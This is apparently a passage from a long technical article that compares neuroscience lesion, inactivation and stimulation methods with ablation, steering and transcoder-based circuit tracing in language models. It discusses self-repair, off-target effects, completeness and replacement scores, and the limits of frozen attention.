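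In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver offers a more general criterion called mutual manipulability. On his account, a component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if it is part of the system that behaves, changing its activity can change the behaviour, and changing the behaviour can change its activity. Removing or activating the component tests the bottom-up effect, from component to behaviour. To test the top-down effect, a researcher gets the animal to perform the behaviour and records what the component does, much as in the first of Kupfermann and Weiss's tests.

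In the 2013 experiments, the Fdg neurons meet Craver's criterion and the LPE neurons fail it in both directions. Killing or warming the Fdg neurons changed feeding, and offering sugar to a hungry fly changed their activity. The top-down evidence is less clear in the 2022 recordings, where sugar on the proboscis did not activate the Fdg neurons. If these neurons take their input from the legs or throat, they might still be part of the mechanism for a natural meal but contribute little to a response evoked by touching only the mouthparts. The criterion therefore has to be applied to a specific behaviour, and "feeding" may be too broad.

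The criterion also does not cleanly separate a part from a power supply. Cutting the supply silences a radio, but changing the station leaves the supply essentially unchanged, so the supply fails the top-down test for station selection. Turning up the volume, however, draws more current. Active brain tissue also receives more blood, so a researcher who measured only blood flow could find effects in both directions. The result depends on whether the component changes with the particular thing to be explained, such as which station is playing, or only with the system's overall level of activity.

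Sensory organs raise a similar difficulty. Barack, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A call for more clarity around causality in neuroscience*, consider an animal that has learned to fear a sound. Many neuroscientists would agree that processing in the amygdala, not the ear, causes the fearful behaviour. Yet deafening the animal would abolish its response to the sound, and playing the sound to evoke the response would also activate the ear, so the ear passes Craver's test if the whole animal counts as the system. Barack and colleagues trace the disagreement to two meanings of "cause". In the broad sense, a cause is anything the behaviour depends on, including the ear. In the narrow sense, causes are the events that produce the behaviour. Neuroscientists who use the narrow sense exclude the ear because it isn't specific to fear. It is no more involved in fear than in any other behaviour that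 depends on hearing, whereas the amygdala has a central role in storing and recalling fearful memories.

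## How lesions and stimulation can mislead, in brains and in networks

A removal or activation experiment can mislead even when researchers agree on what "necessary" and "sufficient" mean. Silencing one area may disturb another, or a second copy of the area may hide the loss. A researcher who finds exactly which part a behaviour depends on may still not know what that part does. Neuroscientists have documented these problems, and interpretability researchers face versions of them whenever they ablate or steer part of a language model.

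### Off-target disruption

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff et al., 2015) compared temporarily disabling a brain area with permanently removing it. The researchers targeted the motor cortex in rats that had learned a specific pattern of movements. In zebra finches, which learn a courtship song, they targeted Nif, which sends signals to a song-control area called HVC.

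Temporary silencing severely degraded both skills, which would normally lead a researcher to call the silenced areas necessary. But after permanent lesions of the same areas, the skills recovered on their own. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes the same conflict in several studies of motor and sensory areas, where animals with permanent lesions either show no deficit or recover within a few days.

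In the finches, Otchy and colleagues traced the conflict to HVC. Silencing Nif immediately disturbed HVC's activity, and the song broke down. After a lesion, the song returned as HVC adjusted its activity over the following days, so HVC can support the song without Nif once it has adapted. The silencing experiment showed how much HVC relies on its usual input but revealed little about what Nif itself contributes to the song. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who was not involved in the work, says in The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that one could have suspected such effects at a distance but that nobody had shown them so explicitly.

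A permanent lesion does not automatically give the better answer, because it can cause other regions to degenerate. Recovery after a lesion could mean either that the area was never directly involved or that another area took over its work. The finch result is convincing because Otchy and colleagues also recorded what happened in HVC. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015), Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, says that the brain operates on several time scales, so any one manipulation may show only part of what is happening.

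Silencing can also disturb tissue next to the target. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, researchers used light to silence excitatory neurons in the upper layers of monkeys' primary visual cortex. Activity at the target fell as intended, but responses in the neighbouring network became unstable. Some neurons stopped responding to images, some responded more strongly, and some showed a mixture of the two.

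The same problem can arise in language models because each layer learned to work with the usual output of earlier layers. Suppose a component always writes between 9 and 11 along some direction in the residual stream, depending on which country the text is about. A later component that handles grammar works only if the value is above 5. Setting the first component's output to zero stops the model from naming the capital of France, but it also breaks the grammar component, so the model fails at almost everything. Setting the output to its average of 10 removes only the information about the country. A researcher who tried only zero could mistake a permissive cause for an instructive one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the results of activation patching, in which researchers copy activity from one run of a network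 into another, also vary with how they corrupt the input and which measure of success they choose.

Stimulation can mislead in a similar way. Suppose feature A is the only input to feature B, which has an activation threshold of 1. Each unit of A's activation adds 0.05 to B's preactivation. On ordinary text, A never exceeds 4, so it adds at most 0.2 and B stays off. A researcher who sets A to 40 adds 2.0 and switches B on. The experiment would show that A can activate B, even though it never does so on ordinary text.

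### Acute silencing and retraining

A language model's weights normally stay fixed during use. If a researcher ablates a component, the later layers receive an unfamiliar input and, unlike HVC, cannot adjust to it over time. Ablation in a frozen network therefore resembles acute silencing, and its results correspond to the period when the finches sang badly. A large drop in performance may mean that the component performed the computation of interest, or only that the unfamiliar input disrupted the later layers.

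To imitate a chronic lesion, researchers would permanently remove a component and continue training the rest of the network. If the behaviour returned after very little training, the later layers probably needed only a small adjustment. But training can also build a new mechanism, so recovery alone would show that the network can produce the behaviour without the component, not that it already did so before the removal.

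Two controls would help separate these explanations. A researcher could allow training to change only the scale and offset of the signals entering later layers, which is closer to how HVC adjusts its own activity than unrestricted retraining is. The researcher could also compare how much training the ablated network needs to recover the skill with how much a network that never had the skill needs to learn it. If the ablated network needed 100 steps and the other needed 100,000, most of the original mechanism probably survived the ablation.

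### Redundancy and recovery

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied a case in which removing one component has surprisingly little effect. Mice have a premotor area in each hemisphere that helps plan movements. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has already chosen, neurons on both sides show preparatory activity that predicts the movement. Li and colleagues used light to silence the area during this wait and recorded the effect on the plan.

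When the experimenters silenced one hemisphere, its preparatory activity briefly went off course and then returned to the pattern for the correct movement. When they silenced both hemispheres, the activity did not recover. In other experiments they cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the hemispheres, and found that each side could maintain its activity independently.

Hu and colleagues use this work to show how several perturbations can reveal an organization that a single one would miss. If only one hemisphere held the plan, silencing it would have destroyed the plan. If the hemispheres held separate copies but never exchanged information, the silenced side could not have recovered the right pattern. If neither could hold the plan alone, cutting the connection between them would have ended the activity on both sides. The results fit two copies, each able to persist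 alone and restore the other.

Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) ran a follow-up with more mice, *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*. They trained mice to feel the position of a pole with their whiskers, wait 1.7 seconds, and lick left or right to report it. Over 79 sessions with 27 mice, temporarily silencing one hemisphere reduced correct choices from 83.9% to 77.3%. By the end of the wait, neurons had regained most of their selectivity, the difference in firing rate between left and right trials (2.24 spikes per second, against 2.87 without silencing). Silencing both sides early in the wait abolished the selectivity, so the one-sided averages could mislead a researcher into concluding that the area contributes little.

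The averages also hide large differences between mice. In some, each hemisphere kept its information while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left hemisphere abolished selectivity in the right, and neither recovered afterward, but silencing the right had little effect on the left. The mice had felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained another group with the pole on the left, the asymmetry reversed. So whether one hemisphere could do without the other depended on the individual mouse and on details of its training.

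Redundancy can also span different kinds of brain area. Eye movements in primates depend on the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain, both of which connect directly to the brainstem's movement circuits. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, permanent damage to either area causes only a temporary deficit, but damage to both causes a lasting one. *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions* reports a similar pattern in a preliminary study of macaques performing a memory task. The monkeys improved about eight weeks after a lesion to one frontal lobe but recovered only weakly after a second lesion on the opposite side.

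### Self-repair in language models

Language models can also compensate for a missing component, a phenomenon called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a language model while it recalled facts, and found that another attention layer often compensated by contributing more to the answer. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked token, and lower it less when ablation has already weakened that token. These effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units and so encourages redundancy.

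Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from the whole training distribution instead of one narrow task. Self-repair was common but usually partial, and it varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Later components sometimes overcorrected, leaving the answer better supported than before the ablation.

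Rushing and Nanda identified two of the mechanisms that partly compensate for a removed head. One is the final normalization step, which divides the residual stream by its length. Suppose the length is 10 and the stream's total push towards the correct token is 20, with one head supplying 4. The logit is then 2.0. Without the head, the push is 16, and the logit would fall to 1.6 if the length stayed the same. But removing the head also shortens the vector, say to 9.5, so the logit is about 1.68, and normalization has undone about a fifth of the loss. Rushing and Nanda found that this mechanism could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. The other mechanism involves small sets of neurons that usually lower the favoured token's logit, and lower it less when the head is missing.

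Self-repair happens within a single run of the network and does not change its weights, so it resembles the rapid recovery in Li and colleagues' mice more than the finches' recovery over days. But the mice had a second copy of the plan, whereas the normalization step enlarges whatever remains in the residual stream, whether or not it is correct. A small effect after ablation therefore does not establish that the network contains a backup circuit.

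A researcher can measure compensation by running an ablation in two ways. In one, every later component keeps the activity it had in the normal run, so the change in output is the ablated component's direct effect. In the other, later components respond freely. In the example above, the logit falls by 0.4 when the divisor is held fixed and by 0.32 when it can change, so the compensation is 0.08.

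Self-repair also complicates comparisons with a local replacement model, whose normalization denominators and attention patterns stay fixed. In the example, that model would predict a logit of 1.6, while the original network would produce 1.68. The mismatch would come from the frozen denominator, so it would not show that the transcoder had learned the wrong steps. Researchers could test the transcoder more directly by freezing the same quantities in the original network, but they would learn less about how the network responds when it runs normally.

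### Localization without understanding

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already fully understand, the MOS 6507 processor from an early Atari game console. Another team had mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections from microscope images, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the processor's behaviours.

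Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn from a simulated processor and checked whether it could still start each of three games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these were necessary for only one game, so a researcher could describe them as *Donkey Kong* transistors or *Space Invaders* transistors, and one of each would together show a double dissociation.

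Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple operations, such as addition, and none is specialized for a game. A lesion presumably stops only one game when that game needs an operation that the other two don't use while starting. The lesion results are correct for these three games, but labels that tie a transistor to one game would probably fail on a fourth.

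Recordings from the processor were also misleading. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. They knew from the processor's design that none of the five examples they show had a direct role in setting that brightness. A researcher who labels a transcoder feature from the texts on which it is active can be misled in the same way, because the feature may only correlate with the concept in its label.

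In their processor study, Jonas and Kording also discuss the idea that a scientist understands part of a system after describing its inputs, outputs and the transformation between them well enough to replace it with a synthetic part. A transcoder is such a part, but researchers train it and need not first understand the layer it replaces. Even a perfect substitution on ordinary text would therefore be weaker evidence of understanding than if a person had designed the part from a theory.

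The network counterpart of a *Donkey Kong* transistor is a feature that a researcher labels from its effect on a few prompts. If ablating a feature stops a model from naming Paris, the feature might store a fact about France, recognize questions about capitals, or help to produce any proper noun. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) describe a documented case in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. Researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but later work found that knowing this location did not tell them where to edit the model to change a fact. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the original researchers had found a location that mattered but had not correctly specified what happened there.

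Better experiments can reduce this problem. Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Language models make such narrow tests easier, as the exhaustive addition tests by Ameisen and colleagues showed. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers first state the operation they think a component performs, then predict which later quantities should change when they perturb it, where those changes should occur, and which quantities should stay the same. For example, a component that adds two digits and a component that recognises maths problems might both be necessary for a correct sum, but only the first should change the answer from 7 to 8 when one of its inputs increases by 1.

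### Differences between networks and brains

Researchers can read every unit of a network, copy the whole network, and reset it after each experiment, so they can run the same prompt with and without an ablation and know that nothing else has changed. They can also set one number in the network to zero without altering the ones next to it. In animals, practice, tiredness and arousal vary between trials, and it is hard to silence exactly the intended tissue. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes a trade-off in work on the auditory cortex, where silencing a larger area makes it more likely that the whole target is inactive but also that neighbouring tissue is affected.

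This precision removes targeting errors but not the off-target effects that spread through the network's own connections. Complete access also does not guarantee understanding. Jonas and Kording had every connection and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of simulation, and still could not recover the processor's organization with standard methods.

Replacement models also introduce a difficulty that ordinary lesion studies don't have. An Fdg neuron exists whether or not a scientist has a theory about feeding, but a transcoder feature is part of a learned substitute for the network. To test the feature in the original network, a researcher has to translate it into a change in that network's activity. If the change has no effect, the network may not use the concept, other components may have compensated, or the transcoder may have captured only part of the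 concept. If the change has the predicted effect, other concepts that overlap with the feature's direction may have caused some of it.

Interpretability also has a source of variation beyond differences between individuals. The nearest counterpart of a second mouse is a second network trained from a different random starting point. But a researcher can also train several transcoders on the same network, and differences between their circuits then reflect the measuring instrument rather than variation among networks. In neuroscience, this would be like getting a different wiring diagram from the same brain each time a laboratory rebuilt its microscope.

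With these differences in mind, the main terms correspond as follows.

| In an animal | In a language model | Limit of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Recording from a neuron | Reading a feature's activation on many texts | The feature depends on the transcoder as well as the network |
| Lesion or inactivation | Ablation, by setting a component to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt | The choice of value can change the result |
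| Chronic lesion with recovery | Ablation followed by retraining | Training may create a new mechanism |
| Stimulation | Upward steering | Researchers can easily exceed the natural range |
| Rescue | Restoring a component's normal activity in an otherwise disrupted run | The restored activity may carry several kinds of information |
| Necessity | The behaviour fails under ablation | Self-repair can hide a component's contribution |
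| Sufficiency in a working animal | Steering a component produces the behaviour while the rest of the network runs normally | The result may hold only for some prompts |
| Isolated tissue that still produces its normal rhythm | Circuit-evaluation sufficiency: the circuit reproduces the behaviour with everything else removed or neutralized | Results depend on how researchers neutralize the rest |

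A feature can be sufficient in one of these two senses but not the other. If steering a "say Paris" feature makes a model answer "Paris" to almost any question, the feature is sufficient in the neuroscience sense. But if a researcher neutralized the rest of the network and supplied the prompt about France, the feature would receive no input and the model would not answer "Paris", so the feature would fail the circuit-evaluation test. A larger circuit that includes the "France" and "capital" features might pass. Neither result implies the other, and a reader told only that "the circuit is sufficient" cannot tell which experiment the researchers ran.

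### Whether to borrow neuroscience's standards

Vilas and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers face problems that cognitive neuroscientists have spent decades on, and should adopt their solutions. Their main complaint is that many studies find components with a causal effect and call this a mechanism, without explaining how the network produces its output step by step. They propose describing a system at several levels: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses, the basic operations in that algorithm, and the network parts that carry them out. Findings at one level then limit what can be true at another.

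They also recommend severe tests, which a false hypothesis would probably fail. The exact match between a local replacement model and the original network is not a severe test, because the error terms guarantee it. An intervention that could easily have contradicted the graph is a much more severe test. This standard is useful for both brains and networks because it ranks evidence by what would have happened if the proposed circuit were wrong.

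Hu and colleagues also draw on the history of neuroscience but focus on how researchers get from experiments to claims. They distinguish information present in a network from information the network uses, a component's causal relevance from its role, and the roles of single components from the organization they form together. They add that every conclusion depends on the method of measurement, and that researchers should treat their choice of unit (neuron, feature or circuit) as a hypothesis, which a transcoder study fails to do if it assumes from the start that its features are the right units.

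*A Path Already Walked*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes a narrower case. It argues for a "disciplined import" of tools from network neuroscience, which studies the brain as a graph of connected parts, instead of a loose analogy between brains and transformers. It specifies what a transformer graph must contain for the tools to be meaningful, and it lists eight translations with criteria for deciding that each has failed. It reports no experiments on transformers and does not assume that results from neuroscience carry over. These restrictions make it the most cautious of the three proposals and the easiest to prove wrong.

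Neuroscientists have reservations about their own methods. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, warn that causal experiments are hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network, as it normally is in a language model. Vilas and colleagues report that ambitious efforts to explain cognition from the bottom up, by mapping the brain in fine detail, delivered less than their supporters had promised. Interpretability researchers would therefore be borrowing warnings about these tools more than a proven method for finding mechanisms.

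Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, raises other doubts. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) analysed different versions of the task of finding circuits in multi-layer perceptrons. They proved that many are intractable, meaning that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Some remain intractable even when approximate answers are acceptable. Two of these researchers also helped write the 2024 framework, so they evidently do not see this barrier as a reason to give up on neuroscience's lessons.

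Redundancy makes the problem worse because any group of components might contain a backup, and there are too many groups to test. A network with 100 components allows 100 single ablations, 4,950 ablations of pairs, and about 10³⁰ ablations of groups of any size. A claim that a circuit is complete or as small as possible will therefore often go beyond the evidence. A specific prediction is easier to test. If a graph implies that suppressing one feature will weaken another, a researcher can check that on a given prompt by running the network twice.

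The case for borrowing from neuroscience is strongest where the same problem has already appeared in networks. Networks do self-repair after ablation, and ablation results do depend on the replacement value, so researchers who ignore these effects will make mistakes however different brains are from transformers. The case for the broader frameworks is weaker, because none of the three proposals includes a test of whether researchers who follow it find more accurate circuits.

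### Tests for a proposed circuit

These hazards, together with the definitions from the command-neuron debate, suggest seven tests for a circuit found in a replacement model. Except where noted, the experiments have to take place in the original network.

- Necessity: ablating the component weakens the behaviour, and the result does not depend on choosing zero instead of a typical value.
- Sufficiency: activating the component produces the behaviour in an otherwise working network, or the circuit reproduces it with the rest neutralized. Researchers have to state which of the two they tested.
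- Specificity: the same ablation spares other behaviours of similar difficulty, and preferably a different ablation has the reverse effect. The prompts have to be varied enough to exclude the counterpart of a *Donkey Kong* transistor.
- Correct intermediate steps: a perturbation changes the features between the component and the output in the direction and roughly the amount that the graph predicts, and leaves unconnected features alone.
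- Compensation: researchers measure how later components respond to an ablation, and ablate suspected backups together before they call a component unnecessary.
- Natural range of intervention: the effect appears at activations that the feature reaches on ordinary text. Effects that need much larger values show what the network can do under abnormal conditions.
- Replication by independent methods: a separately trained transcoder leads to the same account, and so does a method that uses no transcoder. Repeating an experiment with the same transcoder checks the experiment but not the units on which it depends.

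## How much of the original network's behaviour the replacement reproduces

Sufficiency, in the circuit-evaluation sense, is the easiest of these properties to measure. Researchers can run the replacement model and check how much of the original network's behaviour it reproduces, or calculate how much of an attribution graph's influence comes from features.

### Agreement on the next token

Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model from their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model. Running without error terms or frozen attention, it chose the same top token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. Agreement rose with the number of features, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders (PLTs).

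The test prompts were harder than ordinary text. The researchers sampled short passages from the Pile, a public text collection, and kept only those where the original network predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. If the network gives its top two tokens probabilities of 95% and 2%, their logits differ by about 3.9. With probabilities of 40% and 35%, they differ by only about 0.13. If the replacement model's errors shift this difference by 1 in favour of the second token, the replacement picks a different token from the original network only in the second case.

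The same replacement model would therefore agree more often on unfiltered text. If it matched the original on 50% of close calls and 95% of easy tokens, and easy tokens made up 60% of a text, overall agreement would be 77%. The measure also depends only on the top token, so a replacement model that lowers the right token's probability from 70% to 30% still counts as agreeing if no other token overtakes it.

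### Reconstruction error

Normalized reconstruction error excludes errors carried over from earlier layers. An error of 0% is a perfect match, and 100% is roughly what a transcoder would get if its output didn't depend on its input. The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5% with 88 active features per token (L0). The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost twice the error, 21.7%, even though it used more than twice as many active features per token, 235.

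These averages can hide large differences between layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained several CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Their best CLT left 27.1% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, using 360 active features per token across all layers. Another version, which used exactly ten features in every layer, left less than 4% unexplained in the last layer but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. The best CLT reduced that share in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

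The poorer reconstruction of the middle layers matters because they contain many of the abstract features that appear as intermediate steps in a circuit. The features nearest the input and output, which are easiest to label, tend to lie in layers that the transcoder reconstructs better. A lower average error also does not guarantee a better replacement. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, the CLT with the worst reconstruction came second of four on the replacement score.

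### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence passes through features. Both start from the scaled matrix $A$ used in pruning and the sum over paths $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$, in which $B_{t,v}$ is the total influence of node $v$ on the output token $t$. Zhuo and colleagues write the scores as

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e} B_{t,e} \qquad\qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_{v} B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_{v} B_{t,v}}$$

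In the replacement score, $e$ runs over the input tokens. Every path traced back from the output ends at either an input token or an error node, because neither has incoming edges. The score is the share of influence that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. In the completeness score, $v$ runs over the feature nodes and the output, which has a weight of 1. $f_v$ is the share of a node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes.

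In the earlier "say Paris" example, the scaled edges into that feature were 0.5 from "France", 0.375 from "capital" and 0.125 from an error node. Suppose that "France" gets all its input from the prompt, "capital" gets 60% from the prompt and 40% from another error node, and "say Paris" is the output's only input. The replacement score is 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.725. The completeness score is (1 + 0.875 + 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.6) / (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.375), or about 0.90. Completeness is higher because it counts a node's input from a feature in full, even if that feature depends partly on errors.

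Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the average scores more than any other change they made, and that adding features brought large but diminishing gains. They give exact values for one example prompt, which the model completes with "telephone". The CLT graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for the PLT graph.

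The two graphs explain almost the same share of each node's input, so their different replacement scores probably come mostly from the number of steps in their paths. Two steps that each retain 80% of the influence leave 64%, while four that each retain 78% leave 37%. The CLT's shorter paths raise its score, but they make its graph a better account of the original network only if that network also takes few steps.

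Pruning lowers the scores further because the researchers count every deleted node as an error. The drop is clear for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 4 points, while reducing it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 12. The default graph has a quarter of the nodes in the largest version, and about 30% of its influence-weighted input comes from error nodes or deleted nodes. The simplified diagrams in published case studies leave out still more.

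### Figures for open models

Several papers from 2026 report how well transcoders reproduce open models. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used PLTs to study how Qwen-3 models extract facts from conversations, update stored memories and use them to answer questions. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) trained a CLT on ESM2, a model that processes protein sequences.

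| Source | Original network | Test material | What the test keeps from the original run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | General text, filtered for correct but uncertain predictions | Nothing | Same top token on about 50% of prompts |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | 50 prompts for each of three memory tasks | Not stated | Same top token on 97.3% to 98.7% |
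| Tsui and colleagues | ESM2, 8 million parameters | Protein families and protein function | Attention outputs | 89% and 82% of the original's score |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 100 text passages, filtered for correct but uncertain predictions | Attention patterns and error terms | Replacement 0.58 to 0.62, completeness 0.89 to 0.90 |

The percentages don't show that the Qwen-3 transcoders are twice as good as the CLT for the 18-layer model. Mao and colleagues used prompts that follow fixed templates and end just before the answer. In the updating task, the model has to choose one of four operations, so few next tokens are plausible. Agreement of 98.7% means two mismatches in 150 prompts, and 97.3% means four.

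Mao and colleagues also don't say whether their test kept the error terms. If it did, and attention was frozen too, rounding would be the only source of disagreement. The average KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, was below 0.003, which is small enough to make this a real possibility. They cite the 98.7% figure to argue that a poor transcoder cannot explain why they found no fact-extraction circuit in the smallest model, but that argument works only if the transcoder achieved the figure without the error terms.

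Tsui and colleagues kept the outputs of the original attention layers because performance fell substantially when errors could also pass through attention. Their 89% is the ratio of two classification scores (0.82 to 0.92), so it isn't the share of proteins on which the two models agree. PLTs given the same attention outputs scored only 0.50.

Scores with the same name can measure different things. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, calculates "completeness" and "replacement" for circuits that users have simplified. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, it counts only features that users have grouped. A user could therefore lower the score by ungrouping a feature, without changing the transcoder or the prompt. A fair comparison of two transcoders needs the same network, prompts, attention settings and scoring rule. Zhuo and colleagues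 keep these the same for their four CLTs.

### Which kind of sufficiency these figures measure

Next-token agreement and the protein scores test sufficiency in the circuit-evaluation sense, because the features have to replace the MLP layers. But these measures mostly test a whole dictionary of features. Showing that 10 million features can reproduce an answer doesn't show that the 55 in a pruned graph can.

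Tsui and colleagues tested small circuits, with an average of 150 features, or less than 1% of the total. These circuits retained 79% of the original network's score on protein families. This is better evidence for a particular circuit, but the high figure is partly a product of the method, because their search kept adding features until the circuit reached at least 70% of the original score or did as well as the full dictionary.

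Completeness and replacement scores are weaker evidence of sufficiency because researchers calculate them from a graph in which the error nodes are still active, and don't remove those nodes to see whether the answer changes. A replacement score of 0.61 doesn't mean that the features alone would produce the right token 61% of the time. None of these measures tests sufficiency in the neuroscience sense.

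These measures also cannot show that the two models share a mechanism. A CLT that matched every MLP output on the test prompts but skipped steps the original network takes would still score perfectly on all of them. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses interventions to test whether individual edges are accurate, and separately uses completeness and replacement scores to measure how thoroughly the features account for the computation.

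Low figures are still informative, because a graph that consists mostly of error nodes can't support a detailed account of the mechanism, whatever its few labelled features seem to show. A graph with high figures is worth testing by intervention.

### Frozen attention

Ameisen and colleagues give examples of three kinds of computation that their graphs can miss. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" token to the output, which shows where the name came from. But the graph doesn't show why the attention heads drew on that token, because the method treats their attention patterns as given.

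The omission is more serious in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answers "B", and the graph traces this to features on the tokens of option B. The graph does not show how the model picked out 1945 as the right year, which is the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation made their graphs essentially useless on many prompts.

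The completeness score doesn't reflect this problem, because it penalizes error nodes, and a frozen attention pattern is a constant in the calculation that adds no error. A graph could score 1.0 and still omit the reason for the answer. Average scores may also give little weight to cases like "Aunt Sally". Zhuo and colleagues, for example, excluded every prompt whose next token had already appeared in the prompt.

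### Error nodes

Error nodes at least mark where an explanation is missing. In one example, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a program that searches for passwords, disguising the request with misspellings and erratic capital letters. The model refuses, and refusal features are active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so a researcher can't trace what in the request activated those features.

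Ameisen and colleagues aren't surprised by this, since the prompt is unlike the text they trained the CLT on. The result also shows that a transcoder may score well on average across ordinary text and still fail on the unusual prompts that a researcher most wants to understand.

Larger dictionaries help, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11% of its value, and doubling the number of active features reduced it by about 9%. If the first trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 76 times as many features. They tested only a fourfold range, so this extrapolation is only a rough indication of the difficulty.

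### Suppressed features

A feature can also matter because it is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lead the model to say it doesn't know. When a question is about a familiar person such as Michael Jordan, features for known people suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers. The graph for that answer includes only active features, so it leaves out the suppressed ones, and it has nothing like an error node to mark the omission.

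The researchers found the circuit by pairing prompts about a known name, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an unfamiliar one, such as "Michael Batkin", and examining the features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works when researchers already suspect which contrast matters. Otherwise, they have tens of millions of inactive features to consider. Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features one at a time to see which inactive ones switch on, although this could miss a feature suppressed by two others.

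Explaining why a known feature stayed off is easier than deciding which inactive features to examine. A feature's preactivation is a sum of contributions even when it falls below the threshold. *DifFRACT* breaks down this sum instead of the final activation, so its method can also be applied to inactive features.

### Incomplete and false accounts

All three omissions make an account incomplete rather than false. The "Aunt Sally" graph correctly shows that information travelled from the first "Sally" to the output. It would be false if it showed the name coming from a feature that the original network didn't use. More features or a better treatment of attention can fill in an incomplete account, but adding detail to a false one may only make it more convincing.

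An incomplete account can lead to false predictions. Suppose a researcher swaps the dates in options A and B, so that the correct answer, 1945, is now option A. If the attention patterns stay frozen from the first run, the heads still draw on option B and the local replacement model will tend to answer "B", whereas the original network can move its attention to A. The graph may be right about how information moved in the first prompt, but "the model copies the letter from option B" doesn't describe how the network answers the question in general.

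The completeness score doesn't distinguish the two kinds of failure either. It falls when a graph has many error nodes, even if every feature and edge shown is correct, and it stays high when the transcoder reconstructs the outputs well through a different computation from the original network's.

### Explaining attention within the graphs

Kamath and colleagues addressed the attention problem by breaking down the score that determines how strongly a head attends from one position to another. The position that receives information is called the query, and the position that supplies it is called the key. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head, then

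$$\text{score} = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j \left( v_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, v_j \right)$$

Here $i$ runs over the features active at the query and $j$ over those active at the key, with activations $a$ and vectors $v$. The full version adds terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term in the sum is the amount by which one pair of features raises or lowers the score. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs, so the researchers list them by size and examine the largest.

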